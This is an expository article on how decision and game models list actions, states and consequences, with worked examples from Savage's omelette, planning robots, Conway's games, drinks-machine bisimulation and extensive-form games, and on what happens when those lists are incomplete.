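# Available actions and states of the world: how closed and open models of a situation affect prediction and planning

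## Actions, states and consequences: the parts of a decision model

A decision model is a simplified description of a situation in which someone has to choose. It lists the actions they can take, the ways the world might be, and the result of each combination. Decision theory uses such models to study how a single agent should choose under uncertainty. Game theory uses them to study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Automated planning, a branch of computer science, uses them in programs that work out sequences of actions.

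An *action* is something an agent can do at a point of choice. In a game, an action is a move. The rules of chess determine which moves are available. White has exactly twenty legal first moves, and each leads to one known position. Someone who wants to cross a river has no such list. They might wade, swim, look for a bridge, wait for somebody with a boat, or walk upstream until the water is shallow, and they have no way to know when they have thought of every option. River-crossing puzzles work only because the solver agrees to ignore options such as bridges.

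### Savage's omelette

A well-known small example of a decision model comes from the statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A man's wife has just broken five good eggs into a bowl when he comes in and offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg lies unbroken beside the bowl and "for some reason" must either go into the omelette or be wasted. The man can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

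| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states. Savage used "the world" for whatever the person is concerned about, here a single egg, and a *state* is a description of the world that specifies everything relevant to the choice except the action taken. The egg's size and colour don't affect the choice, so "good" and "rotten" are sufficient descriptions. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so that exactly one is true. With a dozen eggs that might each be good or rotten, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 states. Savage called a set of states an *event*. For the dozen eggs, "exactly one egg is rotten" is an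 event containing twelve states.

The cells hold *consequences*, which are anything that may happen to the person. Savage included money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. The table has six consequences because it takes washing up into account. For anyone who minds washing a saucer, a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash is a different consequence from the omelette alone.

To choose among the rows the man needs two more things, a probability for each state and a number, called a utility, for how much he values each consequence. Some invented figures will do. Say he puts the chance of a rotten egg at 0.1. He gives 10 to the six-egg omelette, 9 to the same omelette with a saucer to wash, 8 to a five-egg omelette, 7 to a five-egg omelette with a saucer, 6 to a five-egg omelette with a good egg lost, and 0 to no omelette at all. The *expected utility* of each row is the average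 of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

- bowl: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
- saucer: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8
- throw away: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2

The bowl is the best choice by a small margin. With the same utilities, the saucer becomes the best choice once the chance of rot exceeds one in eight, and above three in four he should throw the egg away.

The utilities in a decision model have to measure how much better one consequence is than another, because a ranking alone cannot settle some choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to carrying the umbrella and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the numbers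 are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4.

### Acts as functions

Savage gave the word "act" a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The first row of the table is the act f for which

f(good) = six-egg omelette
f(rotten) = no omelette, five good eggs lost

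and its expected utility, in general form, is U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), the sum running over all states s. An act in this sense is simply a row. If two actions lead to the same consequences in every state, Savage saw no point in telling them apart, so cracking the egg with the left hand and cracking it with the right are two actions but one act.

The definition also includes many acts that nobody could perform. Two states and six consequences allow 6 × 6 = 36 different functions, and the man at the bowl can bring about only three of them. One of the others assigns "five-egg omelette, one good egg lost" to the state in which the egg is rotten, which is a contradiction. Savage's theory nonetheless requires a preference among all such functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains, because the main theorem depends on it. The theorem says that if a person's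 preferences over all these acts satisfy six axioms, then there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function (up to the choice of a zero and a unit), for which the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a February 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, gives a starker example of an impossible act, in which a nuclear attack depends on the flip of a coin.

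The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions rather than as separate kinds of things. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The agent evaluates an act by considering the different ways it could come true, weighting each by its probability given that act. The agent has to rank only propositions that he or she considers possible.

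Savage's list can also be too short, and he raised two objections of this kind himself. The first is that the man may not know what his actions lead to, such as whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette of six. Savage answered by adding states. The egg is good or rotten, and one rotten egg does or does not spoil the omelette, so there are four columns instead of two. The second objection is that one decision leads to another. If the omelette is ruined, the man has to find some other breakfast and calm his wife down. Savage traced this problem to the list of acts, where he would replace "break into bowl" with several longer entries, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, if the omelette is ruined, having toast or taking the family out to eat. A whole plan then counts as a single act, chosen once.

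Both repairs work, and Savage thought that adding states would work in general. But someone has to notice a missing entry before anyone can add it. Savage believed that choosing which simplified "small world" to start with was probably a matter of judgement and experience.

### The consequence function

Textbooks usually start from something plainer than Savage's table. In the simplest case, with no uncertainty, a decision problem has four parts:

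- a set A of actions;
- a set C of consequences;
- a *consequence function* g: A → C, which gives the consequence of each action;
- a preference relation over C, which ranks any two consequences and does so consistently.

The chooser takes an action whose consequence is at least as good as that of every other action in A. The chooser has preferences only over consequences, so an action's rank depends on the consequence that g assigns to it. If g assigns the wrong consequence to an action, that action's rank is unreliable, however clear the chooser's preferences are.

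Under uncertainty, g takes a second argument, the state. If S is the set of states, the function becomes g: A × S → C, and g(bowl, rotten) is the ruined omelette. Fixing the action gives a function from S to C, which is what Savage calls an act. The action is what the man does with the egg, and the act is the row of consequences that g assigns to that action, one for each state.

Savage's method only works if the states are independent of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Lifespan matters to the choice, but the possible lifespans can't be the states, because smoking changes their probabilities. The states could instead describe how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco. Finding such states can take some contrivance.

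Sometimes the chooser does not know g. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, treat this as uncertainty about which causal model of the environment is true. Their decision maker has a family of candidate models and a degree of belief in each, works out what an action would bring about under each model, and averages the results. This extends Savage's answer about the rotten egg to rival consequence functions. The method works only if the family contains a good enough model.

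In a game, each player i has a set of actions Aᵢ, and the consequence depends on what all the players do, so the function becomes g: A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ → C. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* begins with two hunters who set out after a stag and lose sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which takes two people, or hunt a hare, which takes one. Neither hunter's choice alone determines the consequence. A hunter who stays with the stag gets venison if the other does the same, and nothing otherwise.

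For one hunter, this decision is much like the omelette one, with the partner's choice in place of the egg's condition. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that the two cases are no different in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes him calling what other agents do "just facts about an uncertain world". Give a share of the stag a utility of 2, a hare 1 and nothing 0, and let q be the probability that the partner keeps to the plan. Going on has an expected utility of 2q and taking the hare has a utility of 1, so the hunter should go on if q is more than a half. Game theory adds a way to arrive at q. The hunter tries to reason as the partner would, knowing that the partner is doing the same. This method doesn't apply to the egg, whose condition doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. Either way, the columns of one player's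 table are the other player's actions, so the table will lack a column if the list of those actions is incomplete.

### The planner's version

Automated planning deals with sequences of actions, and its models focus on what each action changes. The basic form has a set S of states, a set A of actions and a *transition function* γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. The function is partial, meaning that it is undefined for some pairs. An action a is applicable in state s exactly when γ(s, a) is defined, and the actions applicable in s form the *available-action set* A(s). In chess, A(s) is the set of legal moves in position s.

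*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), lecture slides for a textbook by Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso, describes a robot that moves two containers between three loading docks. Roads join dock 1 to docks 2 and 3. The robot can drive, pick a container up or put one down. Filling in every combination of docks and containers gives 21 actions: nine drives, six pick-ups and six put-downs. If the robot is at dock 1 carrying nothing, with the first container beside it and the second at dock 2, only three of the 21 are applicable: driving to dock 2, driving to dock 3 and picking up the first container. The robot has nothing to put down, and the second container is out of reach.

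Each action has effects, and preconditions that determine the states in which it is applicable. The textbook's own chapter, also titled *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, computes γ(s, a) by applying the effects of a and leaving every other fact as it was in s. Picking up the first container changes where that container is and what the robot is carrying, and the second container stays at dock 2. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state that the previous one produces, and it solves the problem if the last state is a goal state. To get the first container to dock 3, the robot picks it up, drives to dock 3 and puts it down. The number of states grows quickly even in toy problems. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes a robot that carries coffee and mail, with four locations and four yes-or-no facts, which makes 64 states.

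"State" means something slightly different in Savage's egg example than in the dock example. In Savage's table, the state is fixed before the man touches the egg, his actions don't change it, and consequences are a separate set. In a planning model, an action turns one state into another, so its consequence is the next state. In both cases, the calculation covers only the listed entries. The best action in Savage's table is the best one in A, and a solution in a planning model is a sequence of actions from A.

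Savage stipulates that the sixth egg must "for some reason" be either used in the omelette or wasted. Without that stipulation, the man could put the egg back in the fridge. Suppose he assigns a utility of 9.5 to a five-egg omelette with a good egg left over, and 8 to a five-egg omelette with a leftover egg that turns out to be rotten. At the earlier odds, keeping the egg has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.35, which is higher than that of any of the three actions in the table. Analysing those three actions more carefully would not have revealed this fourth one. Savage could exclude it because he invented the example, just as the rules of chess limit White to twenty opening moves. On the riverbank, somebody has to list the actions, states and consequences without that authority. Predictions and plans rest on these lists, so it matters who supplies them and what happens when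 they are incomplete.

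## Describing a situation by its possible moves or by its facts

A chess player can describe a position by saying where the pieces stand, by reciting the moves so far, or by listing the possible next moves, the replies to each, and so on to the end of the game. These descriptions are often, but not always, equivalent. If White's king has moved and returned to its starting square, White may no longer castle, although the board looks exactly as it would if the king had never moved. The placement of the pieces is therefore not enough to determine which moves are legal. A list of legal moves is also not enough to reconstruct the game so far, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Computer scientists, mathematicians and economists have defined each kind of description exactly, and some of their results show when one kind can replace another.

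### Snapshots and histories

In the 1960s the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the *situation calculus*, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In his 1969 version with Patrick Hayes, a situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can write down a complete state, so users of the calculus describe it with facts, such as that it is raining in a certain place. A fact that can be true in one situation and false in another is called a *fluent*. A function much like the planner's transition function γ gives the situation that results from an action.

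Ray Reiter kept the language of the situation calculus but gave "situation" another meaning. *The Situation Calculus Ontology* (Reiter, 1997) defines a situation as a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." The starting situation S₀ is the empty sequence, and do(a, s) is the sequence s with action a added at the end. The situations form a tree that branches at every step. With two actions, there are four situations of length two and 1,024 of length ten. A plan is also a sequence of actions, so it is itself a situation, and a program can look for a plan by searching for a situation in which the goal holds. *Representing von Neumann–Morgenstern games in the situation calculus* (Schulte and Delgrande, 2004) uses the same definition to write games as axioms, since a game tree also consists of sequences of actions.

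The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, has a delivery robot that must fetch a key from a mail room two moves away. The situation in which it holds the key is

do(pick up key, do(move to mail room, do(move to halfway point, S₀)))

which gives the actions in reverse order, the latest first. If the starting state is s₀ and each action has only one possible result, any history that the robot can carry out leads to exactly one state:

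state(S₀) = s₀
state(do(a, h)) = γ(state(h), a)

A state doesn't determine a unique history. A robot that has gone to the next room and come back is in the same state as one that never moved, but the two have different histories. A state that no sequence of actions can reach has no history. Some sequences of actions lead to no state, such as one that begins with unlocking a door when the robot has no key.

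A history thus contains more about the past than a state does. The extra information doesn't improve prediction as long as γ is right, because γ depends only on the present state. The textbook notes, however, that its example ignores the robot's resources. If the model included the battery, the robot that made the round trip might have less charge than the one that stayed put, and the two histories would then lead to different states. Someone could work out this difference afterwards from the histories, but not from the room number alone.

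*Foundations for the Situation Calculus*, by Levesque, Pirri and Reiter, gave axioms for the history reading. The journal's open review of the article turned into an argument about whether the two readings differ. Graham White, a mathematician, suspected that the difference might be one of notation, as when two people build the natural numbers out of different sets and then do the same arithmetic. He first wanted to know when two such models count as the same. Hayes replied that the models are meant to describe the real world, where a state and a sequence of actions are as different as a position and a velocity. In his example, a ball bounces on a table. One person may treat each flight as a state and each bounce as a change of state, and another may do the opposite. The two structures can have the same form, but the axioms will be quite different and the two people may misunderstand each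 other.

White's question has a definite answer for models like the robot's if we consider only information. States and histories are interchangeable if every state has exactly one possible history. The robot's model doesn't meet this condition, and few useful models do.

McCarthy objected that the history reading is a "big bang" interpretation, in which everything starts with S₀. People often want to think about situations without asking how they came about. His example was a driver who overtakes near the top of a hill and later hears that there would have been a head-on collision if another car had come over it. On the snapshot reading, the driver just adds a car to the facts, but the history reading requires a sequence of actions that puts the car there, and the model may not list any action that would.

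### Positions made of moves

The mathematician John Conway went further in the 1970s, with a theory of two-player games that contains no facts apart from moves. The players are Left and Right. Schleicher and Stoll explain in *An Introduction to Conway's Games and Numbers* that a position is a pair of sets, one containing the positions Left can move to and the other the positions Right can move to. Each of those positions is also a pair of sets. The definition isn't circular, because it starts from the position where both sets are empty and nobody can move. Every game must end, and a player loses when it is their turn and they have no move.

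In Nim, players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several heaps. Both players have the same moves available in any position, so each position needs only one set of moves. The table starts at the end of the game and works up to a position with one object in one heap and two in another.

| Heaps | Positions the player can move to | Player to move |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | loses |
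| 1 | none left | wins |
| 2 | none left; 1 | wins |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | loses |
| 1 and 2 | 2; 1 and 1; 1 | wins by moving to 1 and 1 |

If ∅ stands for the empty set, a heap of one is {∅} and a heap of two is {∅, {∅}}. Two heaps of one make {{∅}}, because taking either object leaves the same position. The position in the last row is then

{ {∅, {∅}}, {{∅}}, {∅} }

This expression is enough to work out who wins and how, although it leaves out the heaps and whether the players use coins or matches.

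Schleicher and Stoll call two positions *identical* if they have the same sets of options, and define a looser relation, *equality*. Two heaps of one are not identical to the empty position, because they still allow a move. They are equal to it, because adding them to any other game never changes who can force a win. Heaps of one and two are likewise equal to a single heap of three. From the single heap, a player can move to the empty position, a heap of one, or a heap of two. From the two heaps, a player can move to a heap of one, a heap of two, or two heaps of one, which are equal to the empty position. So even when a position is described only by its moves, whether two positions count as the same depends on what someone wants to know about them.

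The theory works neatly because running out of moves means losing. In chess, however, a player with no legal move loses if the king is in check and draws if it isn't. The set of available moves is empty in both cases, so the result depends on a fact about the board. Schleicher and Stoll mention draws as one reason chess doesn't fit the theory well. In *Conway games, algebraically and coalgebraically*, Honsell and Lenisa (2011) point out that Conway's format also has no payoffs. They describe a game in which two players each call a number, and the first player wins if the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Whatever the first player calls, the second has the same numbers to choose from, so the available choices don't show who is winning. Putting this game into Conway's form requires building the arithmetic into extra moves.

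### Matching moves for ever

Process theory, a branch of computer science that studies interacting systems, has an exact test for whether two states offer the same moves. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) uses a definition in which two states are *bisimilar* if each can match any transition of the other with one that leads to a bisimilar state. More precisely, two states are bisimilar if they are related by some relation R with this property: whenever R holds between two states and an action can take one of them to a new state, the same action can take the other to a new state, and R holds between the two new states.

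The standard example, which *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (2023) credits to the computer scientist Robin Milner, compares two drinks machines. Each takes a coin and then serves tea or coffee. In the first machine, the coin makes both buttons work, and the customer picks a drink. In the second, the coin flips an internal switch to either tea or coffee, and only that drink's button works.

A record of complete transactions would not distinguish the two machines, because both allow "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee" and nothing else. They still aren't bisimilar. The second machine can take a coin and end up with only tea on offer. The first machine has to match this by taking a coin, which always leads to a state where both buttons work. That state allows coffee and the other doesn't, so the match fails at the next step.

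A customer who wants coffee can rely on the plan "insert a coin, press coffee" with the first machine, but the same plan may fail with the second. Some process theorists use tests of this kind to define equivalence. Two processes are *may* equivalent if they can pass the same tests, and *must* equivalent if they are certain to pass the same tests. The two machines are *may* equivalent but not *must* equivalent. So besides the sequences of events that can happen, a planner has to know which actions are available at each point and who or what makes the choice.

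A theorem by Matthew Hennessy and Milner links moves to facts. Their logic has sentences about what actions make possible, such as "after every way of inserting a coin, coffee is available", which is true of the first machine and false of the second. They proved that two states satisfy the same sentences exactly when the states are bisimilar, provided that each action can lead from any state to only finitely many others. Girlando and Montesi, who verified their version of the theorem by computer, extended the logic to include plain facts about a state. They then had to require that bisimilar states agree on those facts.

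The theorem fails without that condition. Two machines of the first kind, one red and one blue, have moves that match forever, so they are bisimilar, but the sentence "the machine is red" is true of only one. A description by moves can replace a description by facts only if every fact that someone cares about eventually affects what some listed action does.

Describing a game only by its possible moves usually keeps everything the players need. Honsell and Lenisa extended Conway's theory to games that may go on forever, treated bisimilar positions as one, and found that the same players still have winning or non-losing strategies. But if both players always have the same moves and never run out of them, this description reduces all such games to a single position whose only option is itself, however much their boards and pieces differ.

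### States as predictions

In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed a version for systems that involve chance. In a *predictive state representation*, the state is a list of predictions for a set of tests. A test is a sequence of actions, each paired with an observation that could follow it, and its prediction is the probability of making those observations if someone takes those actions. The model doesn't need variables for anything hidden inside the system.

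For example, suppose the coin sets the second drinks machine's switch to tea or coffee with equal probability, the machine returns a second coin, and the wrong button does nothing. The machine then has three hidden states, and the table shows the probability that each of three tests succeeds.

| Test | Waiting for a coin | Set to tea | Set to coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a coin, and the machine keeps it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
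| Press tea, and tea comes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Press coffee, and coffee comes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before anyone has paid, the predictions are (1, 0, 0). After a customer inserts a coin, they are (0, ½, ½). If the customer then presses coffee and nothing happens, they become (0, 1, 0), because the switch must be on tea. A customer can keep this list up to date without knowing that there is a switch.

Longer tests add no information. For example, the test "insert a coin, and the machine keeps it; press tea, and tea comes" succeeds half the time if the machine is waiting and never otherwise, so its prediction is always half that of the first test in the table.

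Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that a model with n hidden states never needs more than n tests. The reason is a piece of linear algebra. Each test t has a row of n success probabilities, uₜ, one for each hidden state. If b is the list of probabilities that the system is in each hidden state, the prediction for t is the sum

b · uₜ = b₁uₜ₁ + b₂uₜ₂ + … + bₙuₜₙ

At most n rows of n numbers can be linearly independent, so we can choose n or fewer tests and write the row of any other test as a weighted sum of their rows. The prediction for that other test is then the same weighted sum of the chosen tests' predictions.

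Sometimes fewer than n tests are enough. Suppose a modeller splits "waiting for a coin" into two hidden states, one for machines made in even years and one for machines made in odd years, and the year affects none of the results. The model now has four hidden states, but the two new ones have the same entry in every row, so three tests are still enough. The predictions omit the year of manufacture for the same reason that bisimulation omitted the colour.

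### States recovered from menus

Economists have worked in the other direction and inferred states from the way people value lists of options. David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, as when someone books a restaurant in the morning and orders in the evening. A person who doesn't know what they will feel like eating has a reason to prefer the longer menu. Kreps showed in 1979 that, if someone's ranking of menus meets certain conditions, it is as if the person gave each menu M the value

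V(M) = Σ maxₓ u(x, s)

where the sum runs over a set of *subjective states* s and x runs over the items on the menu. For each state the person takes the value of the best item, and then adds up the results. The states stand for moods or tastes that the person thinks possible, and nobody else has to observe them.

Suppose there are two states. In one, steak is worth 2 and fish nothing. In the other, fish is worth 1 and steak nothing.

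- steak only: 2 + 0 = 2
- fish only: 0 + 1 = 1
- steak and fish: 2 + 1 = 3

The person ranks the longer menu above both short ones. If the person's model had only one state, the longer menu would be worth only as much as its better dish, and so no more than the better short menu. An observer who sees only the choice of restaurant can therefore conclude that the model has at least two states.

The observer can't use Kreps's result to say much more than that, because different sets of states can produce the same ranking. In 2001, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini largely removed this problem by putting lotteries on the menus, such as an item that turns out to be steak with probability 0.3 and fish otherwise. A person's ranking of these menus reveals which preferences they think they may have later, and in this sense the states are unique. The ranking still doesn't reveal how probable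 each state is. The 2 for steak could come from a state with probability ½ in which steak is worth 4, or from one with probability ⅔ in which it is worth 3. Every menu keeps its value if the figures for fish change to match, from a value of 2 with probability ½ to a value of 3 with probability ⅓.

The states this method produces depend on which dishes the menus offer. Suppose that on some of the evenings when the person prefers steak to fish, they would like oysters even more. If no menu offers oysters, the observer groups all the steak evenings into one state. Once a restaurant adds oysters, the observer has to split them into two.

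### Facts that no listed move uses

A *Cartesian frame* describes a situation by both its moves and its facts. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the world that results from each combination. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, when it may be rainy or sunny, has two options, two environments and four possible worlds. The agent can *ensure* a fact if some option makes it true in every environment. It can *observe* a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. Giving the agent more options never reduces what it can ensure, but it can reduce what it can observe. Someone who sees the weather before deciding about the umbrella can observe whether it rains. If they gain the power to make it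 rain on a sunny day, rain no longer counts as something they can observe, because it now depends on their choice.

New options can also cause trouble for a model that has already merged its states. Suppose two drinks machines differ only in that one has a locked front panel and the other an unlocked one, and no button depends on the lock. The machines are bisimilar and give the same predictions for every test that uses the buttons, so a model built from the buttons has one state for both. Every plan that uses only the buttons works equally well on either machine, and pressing buttons will never reveal a mistake in the model.

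Then someone thinks of pulling the panel open. In the model, γ(s, pull) has to be a single state, but pulling opens only one of the two machines that s represents. The modeller has to split s in two, so adding an action can also add states. To do that, the modeller has to know about the lock, which the old list of moves doesn't include. A model that had recorded the lock as a fact would have needed only a rule for the new action.

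Models that start from facts can have this problem too, because the modeller usually picks the facts with certain actions in mind. Savage left the size of the sixth egg out of his states because it made no difference to any of his three actions. If a neighbour offers to buy large eggs, the size matters, but the table doesn't record it. A complete state of the universe, in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, would include the size of the egg and the lock on the machine, but the states people can write down include only the facts that somebody expected to need.

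## What the rules of a game take to be complete

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book with which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded modern game theory, defines a game as the totality of the rules that describe it. Anyone who breaks these rules is no longer playing the game. A chess player who pockets the opponent's queen, for example, has stopped playing chess rather than made an unusual move. The list of moves in a game is therefore complete by definition, unlike any list of ways to cross a river. The consequence function g of a game depends on this completeness at several points.

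### The extensive form

The *extensive form* of a game sets out its rules move by move. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, illustrate it with two people who have to share two identical objects. The first person proposes a division, and the second accepts or rejects it. If the second rejects it, neither gets anything.

An extensive form has five parts:

- a set of players;
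- a set H of *histories*, which are the sequences of actions that can occur, including the empty sequence at the start and every beginning of a longer history;
- a rule for who moves after each unfinished history, which may be a player or chance;
- *information sets*, which group together the histories that the player to move can't tell apart;
- a *payoff* for each player at the end of each finished history, which is the player's utility for that result.

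The sharing game has ten histories. One is empty, three consist of a proposal (both objects to the first person, one each, or both to the second), and six consist of a proposal and a reply. The available-action set is not a separate part, because H determines it:

A(h) = {a : (h, a) ∈ H}

An action is available after history h exactly when adding it to h gives another history in H. H therefore determines which actions are available after each history in the game.

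Each information set in the sharing game contains one history, because the second person hears the proposal before replying. If the second person had to reply without hearing it, the three proposals would form a single information set, and the same actions would have to be available after each. If a counter-offer were possible only after the greediest proposal, the second person could tell from the available replies whether the first person had made that proposal.

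A *strategy* specifies an action for every point at which a player might have to move. The first person has three strategies. The second has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because each strategy includes a reply to each of the three proposals. To find the consequence of a pair of strategies, we start from the empty history and keep adding the action that the mover's strategy prescribes until the game ends. This defines the consequence function, which assigns one of the six finished histories to each of the 24 pairs. No pair leads to the second person grabbing an object and running off, because H contains no such history.

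### Complete rules can still be inconsistent

*Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) defines non-cooperative game theory as "the theory of games with complete rules". This branch of game theory starts from the choices of individual players, and its rules are complete if they specify who can do what at every point. Some economic models include an auctioneer who tells everyone the prices, and cooperative game theory uses axioms to restrict the solution, for instance to efficient results. In a non-cooperative game, only the players and chance determine what happens, so the rules have to cover everything that can happen.

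Completeness concerns one decision point at a time, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that it doesn't guarantee a working consequence function. They set out three requirements for one:

- every outcome results from at least one combination of strategies;
- every combination of strategies results in an outcome;
- no combination results in more than one outcome.

A player's forgetfulness can make an outcome unreachable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which a driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether one has already gone by. Any plan without randomisation therefore prescribes the same action at both exits, so the driver either leaves at the first or misses both, and never gets home. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger follow the usual practice of excluding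 such forgetfulness, and under that assumption every outcome is reachable.

Some combinations of strategies have no outcome at all. In one of their examples, a single player chooses 0 or 1 at every moment from time 0 onwards, and time is continuous. The rules are complete, since the same two actions are available at every moment. The player adopts this strategy:

- at time 0, choose 1;
- at any later time, choose 0 if every earlier choice was 1, and otherwise choose 1.

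If the player chose once a second, the result would be 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. In continuous time, no set of choices follows the strategy. Suppose the player never chooses 0. Then every choice before time 1 was 1, so the strategy requires 0 at time 1, a contradiction. Suppose instead that the player chooses 0 at some time t. The strategy allows this only if every earlier choice was 1, including the one at t/2. But every choice before t/2 was also 1, so the strategy requires 0 at t/2, which is again a contradiction.

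Continuous time has no first moment after time 0 at which the player could switch. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also construct a one-player game in which the strategy "always continue" fits three different outcomes, because the game has no decision point where the player would choose among them. They prove that whether every strategy combination has an outcome depends on how the possible histories branch, not on what the players know. Games whose moves come one after another, as in chess, meet all three requirements as long as no player is forgetful.

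### The closures written out

Schulte and Delgrande write games as axioms in the situation calculus. They prove that all models of their axioms for a game are isomorphic, which means that any two structures satisfying the axioms differ only in what their elements are. The axioms therefore leave nothing about the game open, since every true statement about it follows from them. The result covers games with at most countably many actions, and it extends to the payoffs if these are continuous.

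To get this result, the axioms have to state what the game contains and also that it contains nothing else.

| Closure | What the axioms state | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Every player is one of those named | A bystander who joins in |
| Actions | Every action is one of those named | A move that nobody listed |
| Availability | Each named action is either possible or impossible in each situation | A listed move made when it isn't allowed |
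| Situations | Every situation results from the start through finitely many actions | A position that arose without anyone moving |
| Infinite histories | An endless sequence belongs to the game if all its finite beginnings do | A game with no limit on its length that nevertheless can't go on forever |

The statements about players and actions are *domain closure* axioms. Schulte and Delgrande's example is a game between two internet servers, in which chance decides what kind of news arrives. Under the axiom for players, anyone who moves is the first server, the second server or chance. Further axioms require different names to stand for different things, so the two servers cannot be the same one. If a game has infinitely many actions, no finite sentence can name them all, so Schulte and Delgrande number the actions and add an induction axiom, which rules out any action that can't be reached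 by counting up from the first.

Suppose we leave the closure of actions out of the axioms for the sharing game. The other axioms are true of the original game, but also of a larger one in which the second person can ask for a day to think, so they don't imply that the second person either accepts or rejects. To draw that conclusion, we have to list the possible replies and also state that there are no others. The closed-world assumption, which logicians use in databases and planning, supplies such statements by default.

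A model of a game needs closures for facts as well. Schulte and Delgrande also axiomatise a variant of the board game Clue, in which players ask one another about their cards to work out which cards are in a hidden pile. In their axioms, every card is either in the pile or held by exactly one player, and cards never move. A player who establishes that nobody holds a card can therefore conclude that it is in the pile. If the card has fallen under the table, the reasoning is still valid but its conclusion is false.

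### What survives when a move is added

Suppose an analyst has solved a decision problem or a game and then learns of one more action. For a lone chooser, the value of the best action can't fall. If u(a) is the utility of what action a leads to, and a′ is the new action, then

max over A ∪ {a′} of u(a) ≥ max over A of u(a)

because the chooser can always ignore a′. This assumes that the new action leaves the chooser's preferences and the consequences of the old actions unchanged. The old recommendation may no longer be the best one, as when the man with the omelette realises he can put the sixth egg back in the fridge, but following it brings the same result as before.

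With an opponent, even this much can fail. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. A player's *guaranteed value* is the most that the player can be sure of getting whatever the opponent does:

v = max over a in A of (min over b in B of u(a, b))

Here A contains the player's own actions and B the opponent's. In the following invented game, the numbers are payoffs to the player who chooses the row, and the opponent can at first choose only the first two columns.

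| | Left | Middle | Right (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Without the new column, Top guarantees the row player 2 and Bottom guarantees 1, so the row player should choose Top. Once the opponent also has Right, Top guarantees only 0, while Bottom still guarantees 1. The most the row player can guarantee falls from 2 to 1, and a row player who doesn't know about Right will still choose Top and may get 0. Adding a row can't lower the row player's guaranteed payoff, because the row player can leave it unused. Osborne and Rubinstein ask their readers to prove that, in a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium, forbidding a player one of their actions never leads to an equilibrium in which that player does better.

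In other games, a player's own new action can make that player worse off. Suppose a lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower can only repay it. A repaid loan is worth 2 to each of them and no loan is worth 1 to each, so the lender lends. Now suppose the borrower can also default, which is worth 3 to the borrower and 0 to the lender. Once the borrower has the money, the borrower would rather default. The lender foresees this and refuses the loan, so both get 1. The borrower's guaranteed value is 1 in both games, since the lender can always refuse, but the new action lowers the borrower's predicted payoff from 2 to 1 even though the borrower never uses it.

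### Commitments and threats

The borrower would be better off without the option to default, and might pay a lawyer to remove it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such moves in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and pointed out that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because it lets them make promises that others can rely on.

Threats have the same problem as the borrower's promise. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, player 1 can end the game at once, in which case she gets a payoff of 1 and player 2 gets 2. Otherwise player 2 chooses between a result that gives both of them 0 and one that gives her 2 and him 1. He would like her to end the game, so he threatens to choose 0 for both if she doesn't. She has no reason to believe him, because if he has to choose, he will prefer 1 to 0. She therefore lets him choose, and gets 2.

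Suppose player 2 can open the game by leaving an agent irrevocable instructions to carry out the threat. In the extensive form, this move reduces one of his later action sets to a single action. If player 1 learns of the instructions before she chooses, she ends the game at once, and he gets 2 instead of 1. Posting a bond would also work. If he forfeits 2 by choosing the result that favours her, that result is worth –1 to him, so he would prefer to carry out the threat and get 0.

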